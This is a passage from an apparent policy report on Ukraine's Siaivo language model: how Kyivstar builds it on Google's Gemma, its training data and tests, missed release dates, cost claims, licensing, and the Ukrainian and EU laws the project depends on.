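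The project also helps Kyivstar commercially. Reuters reported that the model would first support government applications and Kyivstar's own platforms. Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, has backed similar models in Kazakhstan and Pakistan, according to Intelligent CIO Europe. In autumn 2026, Kyivstar announced that it was buying the Ukrainian cloud provider GigaCloud (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Цифрові сервіси зросли на 69% та забезпечили п'яту частину доходу Київстар*, 2026). If businesses adopt Siaivo, Kyivstar could rent them the servers to run it.

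A company can fairly gain from work it pays for, but the terms of the transfer matter. The partners have not published a budget or said whether the state will receive the training data and tools along with the weights. With only the weights, the ministry could run Siaivo but would struggle to produce the next version without Kyivstar.

### Turning Gemma into Siaivo

#### Choosing a base

Starting from an existing model avoids most of the cost of training. Google trained the largest version of Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could collect in Ukrainian. Gemma has already learned grammar, arithmetic and a great deal about the world, so Kyivstar can concentrate on what the model does badly in Ukrainian.

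The partners announced in December 2025 that they had chosen Gemma 3, as dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs and Kyivstar have chosen an AI model* reported. Two people told Reuters that Meta's Llama and models from France's Mistral were also under consideration. The ministry avoided closed systems such as ChatGPT because it didn't want to rely on them, partly with military uses in mind. It also rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, although its later policy, from July 2026, would allow Chinese open models.

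Besides controllability and its existing command of Ukrainian, the partners gave these reasons for choosing Gemma:

- It performed well in several languages, according to a ministry document that Reuters cited. It supports about 140, including Ukrainian, as razomua.media's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM* reported.
- It offered the best balance between performance and the computing it needs, according to УкрІНТЕІ's *УКРАЇНСЬКА LLM НА ОСНОВІ GEMMA ВІД GOOGLE*.
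- Kyivstar said that choosing Google strengthened technological and economic ties with the United States, where the company had just listed its shares.

Strengthening ties with the United States is a reason to choose an American supplier, but it is not evidence of how well the model writes Ukrainian. Google's offer of computing presumably counted in its favour too. The partners haven't published the scores from their comparison, so outsiders can't tell how close Mistral or Llama came.

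#### Adapting the tokeniser

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model reads it. Common English words are usually a single token, but Ukrainian words often need several because they have many different endings.

Take the sentence "Мені потрібна довідка про місце проживання" ("I need a certificate of residence"). The two divisions below are illustrations, not the output of any particular model:

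- **General tokeniser:** Мені · потріб · на · дов · ідка · про · місце · прожив · ання (9 tokens)
- **Ukrainian tokeniser:** Мені · потрібна · довідка · про · місце · проживання (6 tokens)

The model takes nine steps to write the first version and six to write the second. A 300-token answer would shrink to 200 tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the user would wait a little over three seconds instead of five, and the cost of writing the answer would also fall by a third.

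Lapa's developers measured a ratio of this size for their model, which is also Ukrainian and built on Gemma. They replaced 80,000 of the roughly 250,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and Lapa then needed one and a half times fewer tokens for the same tasks, according to Lviv Polytechnic, whose researchers contributed to the project. The partners have not published a ratio for Siaivo.

Replacing a token discards the list of numbers the model learned for it in training, along with some of the model's skill in whichever language used that token. The model then has to learn a useful list for the new token. This limits which tokens Kyivstar can replace, because Siaivo also has to handle Russian and minority languages such as Crimean Tatar.

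#### Training and tuning

Next, engineers train Google's model further on Ukrainian texts. If they use only Ukrainian archives for long enough, the model can lose other abilities, such as writing code or following instructions in English. Developers usually reduce this risk by mixing in general text.

A model at this stage continues documents well but may answer questions poorly, so the team tunes it on example requests with good answers. For a question about benefits, a useful example might show the model asking for a missing detail instead of guessing. These examples strongly influence how the assistant behaves, and people who know the subject need to write or check them.

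Kyivstar is doing all this twice, first with a model of 4 billion weights and then with a larger one. Andrii Zhelezniak of Kyivstar told Економічна правда that the smaller model was mainly a technical step before the larger one. The team used it to practise training, testing and tuning. This makes sense because finding a mistake in the data preparation takes much less computing on a small model.

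### The data

About 90 state bodies, research institutions, media organisations and universities are contributing material, according to InternetUA. Reuters listed court registries, educational publishers, regional archives and records of Russian actions during the war among the sources. The partners are also working out rules for using protected texts, but these rules depend on unfinished changes to copyright law.

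The State Archival Service alone has handed over more than 10 terabytes, which Delo.ua's *Іспит на знання мови* (2026) compared with the text of 70,000 books. A book in plain Ukrainian text takes up about one megabyte, so 10 terabytes would hold around 10 million books. Most of the archive must therefore consist of page images, which take up far more space than text.

If the archive does contain the text of 70,000 books, at 100,000 words each, it holds 7 billion words, or about 10 billion tokens. This is less than a thousandth of the tokens Google used to train the largest Gemma 3 model. Training on the archive could teach Siaivo names, events and legal history that appear nowhere else, but it will not teach the model to reason.

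Archives are less obviously useful for solving the problem Borniakov described. Historical documents and state acts use formal language, some of it in old spelling, and many of the Soviet ones are presumably in Russian. People writing to Diia use short, informal sentences with spelling mistakes and mixed languages, so the model will need examples of that writing too.

Software has to convert the page images to text before the model can learn from them, and it makes mistakes, especially with handwriting and tables. InternetUA reported that in November 2026 the developers asked for volunteers to correct the mistakes. Volunteers compare the converted text with the original scan, fix errors, add missing lines and separate table cells that the software has run together. They also mark which parts are printed and which are handwritten. The project team makes a final check of each page.

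The work needs no technical experience, and it is worth doing because the model may learn the wrong year if the software reads 1918 as 1913 on a thousand pages. But the partners were recruiting volunteers less than two months before the test version was due, so most of the corrected pages will probably go into a later version of Siaivo.

### The tests

More than 70 specialists assess Siaivo in four fields: language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. Reuters reported that their committees have binding authority over the corresponding parts of the model. It is unclear whether they can stop a release, which would be their most useful power because the project is a year late and officials are keen to show a result.

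The specialists look for invented facts, disinformation, discrimination and bias as well as poor Ukrainian. Automatic tests then compare Siaivo with other models.

In August 2026 the ministry, the Ukrainian Catholic University and the language-technology group lang-uk opened the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models work in Ukrainian. According to Delo.ua, the models translate and summarise texts, find information in documents, solve logic and mathematics problems, follow complicated instructions and answer school-leaving exam questions. The organisers published the results, code and test data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

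Kyivstar (2026) told investors in its second-quarter results that Siaivo's trial model ranked first among the smaller models on the Ukrainian leaderboard, but gave no score or margin. Good performance at this size is encouraging because small models are cheap to run. But the ranking is little guide to how the larger model will perform, since that model will have to compete with much stronger ones.

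Publishing the test data lets other researchers check the results. It also lets developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so the organisers should keep some questions private. The ministry helps organise the ranking and is a partner in one of the ranked models, which is another reason to let outsiders run the tests.

The leaderboard did not yet test administrative procedures, legal texts or the handling of personal data, which matter most for Diia, but its organisers planned to add them. Until then, a model could rank highly by summarising articles and passing exams even if it could not tell a displaced family which payment to apply for.

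### Other Ukrainian models built on Gemma

Siaivo has competitors that people can already use. The best documented is MamayLM, from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. INSAIT released version 1.0 in 2025 in two sizes, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and said either could run on a single GPU.

INSAIT coordinated the release with Ukraine's digital ministry. INSAIT reports that version 1.0 beat open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in conversations on Ukrainian subjects. These results show that further training can make up for a considerable difference in size, but they don't show that MamayLM is close to today's best closed models, because GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025.

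INSAIT released version 2.0 in 2026 in two sizes, with 12 billion and 27 billion weights. It includes a free public chat that accepts images and audio and can search the internet. Ukrainian institutions can also ask to connect their own software directly to the models.

Lapa's main contribution is its new tokeniser, which its developers say processes Ukrainian text faster than the original Gemma. Yurii Paniv, who leads Lapa's development, also helped explain the purpose of the national leaderboard, so the ministry's project can draw on this work instead of repeating it.

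| Model | Published sizes | Base | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamayLM 1.0 | 4 and 12 billion | Gemma 3 | Beats open models up to five times larger on Ukrainian tests |
| MamayLM 2.0 | 12 and 27 billion | Gemma 3 | INSAIT reports that it surpasses much larger models |
| Lapa | Not given by Lviv Polytechnic | Gemma | Uses one and a half times fewer tokens |
| Siaivo trial model | 4 billion | Probably Gemma 3 | Leads smaller models on the Ukrainian leaderboard |

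These results come from different tests and from the models' own developers, so they don't show which model is best. They do raise the awkward question of why the ministry should wait for Siaivo if MamayLM is already good and open. The best reasons to wait are the archive data and the prospect of a model that the state owns and can shape. The ministry could give MamayLM, an unmodified Gemma and Siaivo the same questions about public services to find out whether these advantages improve the advice in Diia.

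### Sizes, versions and missed dates

The main promises about the release were:

| When made | Promise |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version by December 2025 |
| January 2026 | Public beta in spring 2026 |
| June 2026 | Development complete by mid-November 2026 |
| August 2026 | Test version by the end of December, open to the public in January 2027 |

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine repeated the spring date at the end of March, when it announced the result of the vote on the model's name. Its *Siaivo* (2026) reports that 136,090 people voted in Diia and 22,601 of them chose Siaivo. The beta did not arrive within the two months the ministry expected.

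The original six-month schedule looks unrealistic in hindsight. The partners took almost that long to announce a base model, much of the data existed only on paper, and the plan to build a small model first added another stage. This doesn't suggest that the project has failed, but after three missed dates, January 2027 is best treated as a target.

InternetUA reported that an experimental small model had passed training, tuning and a closed beta test in June 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake for June 2026. The partners signed their first memorandum in June 2025 and didn't announce the choice of Gemma until December. In mid-June 2026 Zhelezniak told Економічна правда that work on the 4-billion-parameter model was in its final phase, and Kyivstar reported the model's beta test in its results for that quarter.

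Reports also disagree about which version of Gemma the model is built on. InternetUA still named Gemma 3 in August 2026, while Економічна правда named Gemma 4 a day later. Google released Gemma 4 only in April 2026 (Литвин, 2026, *Google випустила Gemma 4*), so the partners couldn't have chosen it in December 2025. They most likely began the trial with Gemma 3 and then moved to Gemma 4 for the large model.

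The large model's reported size also suggests that it is built on Gemma 4. A figure of 26 billion weights, attributed to Kyivstar's third-quarter results, matches a version of Gemma 4, whereas the largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion. The figure is not well established, however, and Компьютерное Обозрение's summary of those results doesn't mention Siaivo.

If it is right, the large model would need less computation than its size suggests. Gemma 4's 26-billion-weight version is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts that uses only some of them for each token, so only about 4 billion weights are active at a time. The GPUs still need enough memory for all 26 billion, but they do about a seventh of the arithmetic that an ordinary model with 27 billion weights requires.

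### Will it be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper?

Tsvok gave no calculation for this claim and didn't name the foreign models he was comparing. The result depends heavily on which models he meant.

Compared with an unmodified Gemma of the same size on the same servers, Siaivo would save money mainly through its tokeniser. If that tokeniser matches Lapa's, Siaivo would be about 1.5 times cheaper. The rest of the claimed advantage, a further factor of 1.7 to 2, would have to come from somewhere else.

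If the assistant's budget had to cover the whole cost of the AI Factory, running any model there would cost about twice the earlier estimate of the 2027 Gemini bill.

The state's servers would be 2.5 times cheaper only if people sent about 17 messages a month each instead of 3.2. Siaivo, with about 4 billion active weights and Lapa's tokeniser, would need roughly 50 GPUs for that load, while the earlier estimate for an ordinary model was more than 140. The AI Factory probably has 32 GPUs of a newer, faster type. The claim could therefore come true if people used Diia.AI much more and most of the factory's capacity went to Siaivo.

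The saving would be smaller if the ministry compared Siaivo with one of Google's cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Siaivo could easily be more than three times cheaper than the largest closed models, which cost many times more per token, but Diia doesn't need those models for certificates and fines.

The leaderboard may eventually help settle the matter, because its organisers want to measure what each model costs to use in Ukrainian. They would need to count staff and idle servers as well as the price of tokens. The comparison should also include the cost of building Siaivo, even though Kyivstar is paying for the first version.

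### How far Gemma frees Ukraine from Google

Running Siaivo on state servers would remove the most urgent risks of relying on Gemini. During development, the project still relies on Google's computing, and Intelligent CIO Europe described it as running on Vertex AI.

#### The licence

The move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 probably matters as much for Ukraine's independence as for the quality of the answers. Google published Gemma 3 under its own terms of use, which prohibit certain uses and require anyone who distributes an adapted version to pass on the restrictions. The terms also let Google restrict use that it reasonably believes violates them.

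Google couldn't switch Siaivo off, but it could tell the state that it was breaching Google's terms. A government would find that hard to ignore, especially if other agencies and businesses had built products on the model. It would also be hard to call Siaivo fully open-source while a foreign company's restrictions applied to everyone who used it.

Gemma 4 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model, including for profit. Users have to keep the licence and copyright notices, and they can lose the patent rights the licence grants if they sue over patents in the model. Google can't withdraw permission just because it dislikes how someone uses the model. If the large Siaivo is built on Gemma 4, the state will have much firmer rights to it. Any trial model built on Gemma 3 remains under the older terms.

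#### The next version

Only Google makes new versions of Gemma. If it stopped publishing them, Siaivo would keep working, but it would gradually fall behind models built on newer bases. The partners couldn't simply continue Google's work, because they have neither Gemma's original training data nor anything like Google's computing power.

They could switch to another open family, such as Mistral. They could reuse the Ukrainian texts, example answers and tests, but they would have to adapt the tokeniser and weights again, because each family has its own. That would take months and mean another large training bill, but the old Siaivo could stay in service in the meantime.

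The state could do some of this work without Google's machines, since the AI Factory's acceptance test included retraining a small Gemma model. Retraining a larger model, or using a full national collection of texts, would take much longer on so few GPUs, and the assistant would need some of those GPUs at the same time.

Kyivstar has agreed to build the model and hand it over, but the partners have not announced who will pay for a second version or how often they will update the model. The switch to Gemma 4 came only a few months after the choice of Gemma 3, so the state may need to settle these questions soon after Siaivo's first release.

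## The laws the project depends on

Gemma's licence covers what Ukraine may do with Google's model, but Ukrainian law determines whether Kyivstar may train that model on a newspaper's archive and what the state owes someone who misses a payment because Diia.AI gave them bad advice. Most of that law is older than the assistant. The ministry discussed several planned changes with Google in May 2026, and in December most of them still seemed to be in preparation.

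### The AI bill

In early 2026 Ukraine had no AI law, and general civil, information and administrative law applied instead, according to *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. The Civil Code, for example, makes the state liable for unlawful acts by its bodies, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as an unlawful act.

The ministry chose to start with voluntary measures. It runs a "sandbox" where companies test AI products under expert supervision. In the sandbox's first year, the ministry received 90 applications and 15 products completed the checks, Главком reported in June 2026. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly and MacPaw, also set up an organisation for the ethical use of AI.

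The working group on a binding law has more than 100 members, including members of parliament, officials and outside experts. It first met in June 2026 at a parliamentary committee, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The members discussed why Ukraine needs a law and how to structure it, so the drafting supposedly under way in May can't have got far.

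Accounts of the deadline differ. Главком wrote that the ministry planned to have the law passed by the end of 2026, but also that the group would draft it during the year. The ministry's draft plan requires only that a bill reach the Cabinet by December 2026. The Cabinet would then have to approve it, and parliament normally votes on a bill twice. No finished draft seems to have been public by early December.

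Ukraine doesn't want to copy the EU's AI Act blindly, but it has limited freedom to depart from it. In March 2026 the European Commission made alignment with EU rules on AI a condition of membership, SUD.UA reported. Ukraine can mostly choose the order and pace of alignment. Its draft AI strategy relies on voluntary rules until 2028 and plans enforcement and full alignment by 2030.

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but the exemption may not cover products that also have civilian uses. An expert quoted by the news site Статус in August argued that the European rules were written for peacetime and ignore the demands of war. This objection doesn't apply to an attack drone, but it is stronger for products with both uses.

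### What the AI Act would require of Diia.AI

Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for. The lightest relevant duty, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires that people know they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. Diia.AI's name alone probably comes close to meeting this requirement. Synthetic speech, such as the portal's spoken replies, must also carry a mark that software can detect, though the Commission proposed giving existing systems extra time to add it.

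Much stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Consider three ways in which Diia.AI might help the soldier's widow:

- It explains which payments exist and what the conditions are. This is probably not high-risk.
- It examines her circumstances and tells her that she qualifies. This probably is, especially if officials rely on the result.
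- It approves or refuses the payment, which clearly is.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If Gemini identifies the service and an ordinary program compares the widow's income with a fixed limit, the comparison probably doesn't count as AI. This gives the ministry a legal reason, as well as a practical one, not to let the language model make decisions.

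The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and test its accuracy. The system must keep logs and allow human oversight. Before using the system, a public body has to assess its effects on people's rights. It also has to tell people that it uses AI in decisions about them and, in many cases, explain the AI's part in a decision. The ministry has published no accuracy figures for Diia.AI, so the ministry would have a lot of work to do before the assistant could decide on benefits.

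These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU agreed to postpone them to December 2027 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, Економічна правда reported. For high-risk systems already in use before the rules apply, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless they change the systems significantly. The delay gives Ukraine more time, but the ministry is preparing to follow rules that the EU is still revising.

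The EU's AI Act doesn't generally bind Ukrainian authorities, but it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, where millions of Ukrainians live. A regulator could argue that the Act applies to Diia.AI when a refugee in Warsaw asks it about a payment.

It seems unlikely that anyone would bring such a case against a country preparing to join. But Google has had duties under the Act since August 2025 as a maker of general-purpose models.

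### Training on protected texts

To train a model on a text, a developer must copy it. Ukraine's 2022 copyright law generally requires the owner's permission for copying, except for listed free uses such as quotation and teaching. None of these exceptions clearly covers a mobile operator copying whole archives to train a commercial model. Copyright does not cover laws, court decisions or ordinary reports of the day's news. It protects most other writing until 70 years after the author's death.

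EU law has a specific exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns in texts or data. Directive 2019/790 sets it out in two articles:

- Article 3 covers research organisations, libraries, museums and archives. They may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and the owner can't opt out.
- Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. They may also copy works they can lawfully access, but the owner can forbid it. For texts online, the owner should do so in a form that software can read.

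The ministry has promised amendments to civil legislation that would introduce such a rule, but it hasn't published their wording. Its draft plan sets a deadline of December 2027 for a mechanism for training models on protected works. Siaivo is supposed to open to the public in January 2027, eleven months earlier. The developers of the first version will therefore have to rely on permissions and unprotected texts or accept some legal risk.

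On 4 November 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers approved a separate intellectual property strategy to 2030. The government's summary mentions EU integration, the protection of rights and the creative industries, but not AI training.

#### A newspaper archive

Suppose Kyivstar wants to train Siaivo on the archive of an invented regional newspaper, founded in 1930 and still publishing.

The editor's signature might not be enough under current Ukrainian law. Since 2023, the rights to articles by staff journalists have normally belonged to the employer. Before that, the Civil Code gave them jointly to the employer and the journalist unless a contract provided otherwise. Freelancers may have kept the rights to their articles.

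The oldest issues aren't always free to use either. For authors cleared of false charges after their deaths, Ukrainian law has long counted the 70 years of copyright from the date they were cleared. Articles by a writer shot in 1937 and cleared in 1989 would be protected until the end of 2059.

An EU-style exception would make some of this unnecessary:

| Situation | Ukrainian law now | EU rule |
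|---|---|---|
| Kyivstar copies the newspaper's open website, which has no opt-out | Needs permission | Allowed under Article 4 |
| The website has a machine-readable opt-out | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| A university copies the website for research despite the opt-out | No clear right to copy everything | Allowed under Article 3 |
| The newspaper has closed and nobody can find the owners | Nobody can give permission, so copying is risky | Allowed with lawful access, unless the owners had opted out |

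The last case matters in Ukraine because the war has closed newspapers and scattered their owners. If an owner doesn't respond, current law treats this as a refusal, while Article 4 treats it as consent.

Article 3 covers only research, so it wouldn't allow the university to pass its copies to Kyivstar for a commercial product. Neither article would allow Siaivo to reproduce the newspaper's stories for users. The newspaper might also have named a suspect who was later acquitted, and a copyright exception doesn't settle whether a model may be trained on that name.

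Copyright law applies country by country, and Siaivo's initial training takes place outside Ukraine. If the servers are in the EU, the copies made there may fall under the European exception, while the copies made in Kyiv to prepare the data fall under Ukrainian law.

#### Authors, publishers and developers

European authors' and publishers' groups have argued that the opt-out wrongly puts the burden on rightsholders. A small newspaper may not know that it has to opt out, or how. If it opts out after a company has trained a model, the company doesn't have to retrain the model. Publishers also worry that people will get the substance of an article from a chatbot and never visit the site that paid for the reporting. Article 4 gives them no compensation for this unless they opt out and negotiate a licence.

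Courts are still deciding how far the exception goes. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception didn't cover its models' memorisation of song lyrics. Earlier that year a Hungarian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice about a publisher's claim against Google over Gemini's use of press articles. Google presumably trains Gemini outside Ukraine, though, so it would gain less from a Ukrainian exception than Kyivstar would.

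Developers can argue that Ukrainian is badly represented in existing models. The draft strategy describes legal uncertainty over data as the main barrier to using it for AI. It estimates that 60 billion tokens of good Ukrainian text are openly available, less than half a percent of what Google used for the largest Gemma 3. The goal for 2030 is 200 billion tokens in one of the strategy's tables and 150 billion in another. Developers can also point out that foreign companies have already trained on Ukrainian websites, so a strict national rule mainly holds back teams in Ukraine.

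An exception with an opt-out looks like the right choice, partly because Ukraine will have to adopt both articles to join the EU. But the state could also pay newspapers for complete, corrected archives. These would be more useful for Siaivo than what Kyivstar could copy from their websites, and the money would go to the people who wrote the texts.

### Personal data and foreign servers

Ukraine's 2010 law on personal data treats countries in the European Economic Area as providing adequate protection, so sending data to servers in the EU is generally lawful if the ministry has a proper basis for using the data. If a name gets through the gateway, the transfer isn't automatically illegal, but it contradicts the ministry's promise that Gemini receives only anonymised text.

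The law also gives people the right to be protected from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. This matters little when the agent issues a residence certificate, because the user asked for it, but it would matter a great deal if the agent refused a benefit. The law doesn't explain in any detail who would have to review the refusal or how quickly. In November 2024 parliament approved at first reading a replacement law modelled on the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which gives people a right to have a human review many such decisions.

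The 2022 permission to keep state registers in foreign clouds lasts only as long as martial law. It matters more for backups than for Diia.AI, because Diia.AI keeps register data out of Google's cloud. If the state wants a permanent data centre abroad, it will need a rule that also applies in peacetime.

#### The June 2026 cloud bill

In June 2026 the ministry proposed a bill that would give it all state powers over cloud services, which several bodies now share. Companies would deal with one authority and submit fewer documents to join the list of providers that may serve the public sector, Компьютерное Обозрение reported.

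The bill would also abolish the mandatory model contract, a standard text that the state and its cloud providers must currently use and can't adapt to their needs. The ministry could then more easily get the guarantees it needs from Google, but a small agency with no cloud lawyers may sign whatever a large provider offers. The bill requires contracts to include certain key terms, and how well they protect such an agency will depend on what they are.

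A single authority would probably be quicker, but the ministry has its own interests. It uses Google's cloud and has its own AI data centre, and it would set policy for companies that compete with both. In June the bill was still a ministry proposal and had yet to go through parliament.

### Rules for large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers online services that carry other people's content. These services must deal with reports of illegal material and explain why they remove posts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, must also assess the risks they pose to society and undergo independent audits.

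The EU's Digital Markets Act limits the power of "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses need in order to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above a rival's in search results. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been a gatekeeper since September 2023. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must let competing AI services use features of its Android phones.

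Neither law has much to do with Diia.AI, which doesn't publish users' posts. The Digital Markets Act can apply to cloud services, but when the Commission opened investigations into cloud services in November 2025, it chose those of Amazon and Microsoft. The laws were most likely discussed with Google because Ukraine has to adopt EU digital rules before it can join the EU. Deputy prime minister Taras Kachka discussed that part of the membership negotiations with parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026.

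Copying these laws literally also wouldn't work. Both use a threshold of 45 million users, which is more than Ukraine's population, so a Ukrainian law with the same number would apply to nobody. Parliament could set a lower threshold, which might cover successful local companies as well as Google. It could instead apply the Commission's list of companies, which would be simpler but would leave the choice to Brussels. Google would probably prefer the Commission's list, since it already has to comply with those decisions.

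### The national AI strategy

The Ministry of Digital Transformation opened a draft strategy for comment on 30 March 2026. The draft aimed to make Ukraine one of the top three countries for AI in the public sector by 2030, according to the ministry's *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026). The June version is vaguer and aims for "leading positions" in the public sector and defence. A second consultation ran from 15 to 30 June.

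The Cabinet was preparing to approve the strategy, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*, but it doesn't appear to have done so by December 2026. The first deadlines in the accompanying plan have arrived. By the end of December, the ministry is supposed to have the AI bill ready and a Ukrainian language model available under an open licence that permits commercial use.

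The main target for Diia is to increase the number of services on the portal that use AI from one in 2026 to 50 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The plan requires only 20 by December 2027, so most of the growth to 50 would have to come in the following year.

The strategy has no budget total and provides only that the responsible bodies will use money already assigned to them and other lawful sources. The investors and donors it is meant to attract will find little in this version to base a decision on.

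The computing targets are odd. The strategy puts Ukraine's total AI computing capacity in 2026 at 0.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) and sets targets of 10 for 2028 and 50 for 2030. The increase from 2026 to 2030 is dev.ua's "500 times". But a single NVIDIA H100 can do about one petaflop at the precision the strategy specifies, ten times the strategy's 2026 figure for the whole country. If the AI Factory has 32 newer B200 GPUs, its peak is about 72 petaflops, and Ukraine passed the 2030 target this summer.

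The ministry may have used an old estimate or mixed up its units. Either way, it should correct the figures before the Cabinet approves them. The 2030 target for private investment in AI computing, UAH 750 million, also looks low. It is a little over three times the price of the small AI Factory, although the strategy calls for data centres tens of times larger than existing ones.

### A ministry with several roles

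The ministry promotes AI, builds Diia.AI and buys the hardware to run it. It is also preparing the AI bill and the copyright amendments, and the draft strategy makes it responsible for monitoring its own results. These roles create a conflict of interest, and the ministry's dependence on Google's free service adds to it.

This can distort the rules even if everyone is honest. Suppose officials have to decide whether telling a widow that she qualifies for a payment counts as high-risk. They know that a yes would delay the assistant's next feature, and that the strategy's target is 100 services by 2030. They may settle on a narrow definition of high-risk without seeing it as self-serving.

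The ministry has some good replies. Few people in the Ukrainian state understand these systems, and many of those who do work at the ministry. Parliament hosts the working group and will vote on the bill. Kyslyi also argues that caution in developing AI is too risky for Ukraine, according to Shevchenko's interview. The draft strategy itself says that Ukraine needs a regulator that meets the EU's standards of independence, with its own money and experts.

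These replies are more convincing about writing the law than about supervising Diia.AI. The bill to create the regulator isn't due until June 2028, and the regulator would start work after that. The ministry plans to publish information about the algorithms used in public services on a "transparency panel" by December 2027. This would be useful, but the ministry would decide what to show.

Parliament's human rights commissioner already supervises the protection of personal data and doesn't answer to the ministry. Without waiting for a new law, the commissioner could test what the gateway lets through.
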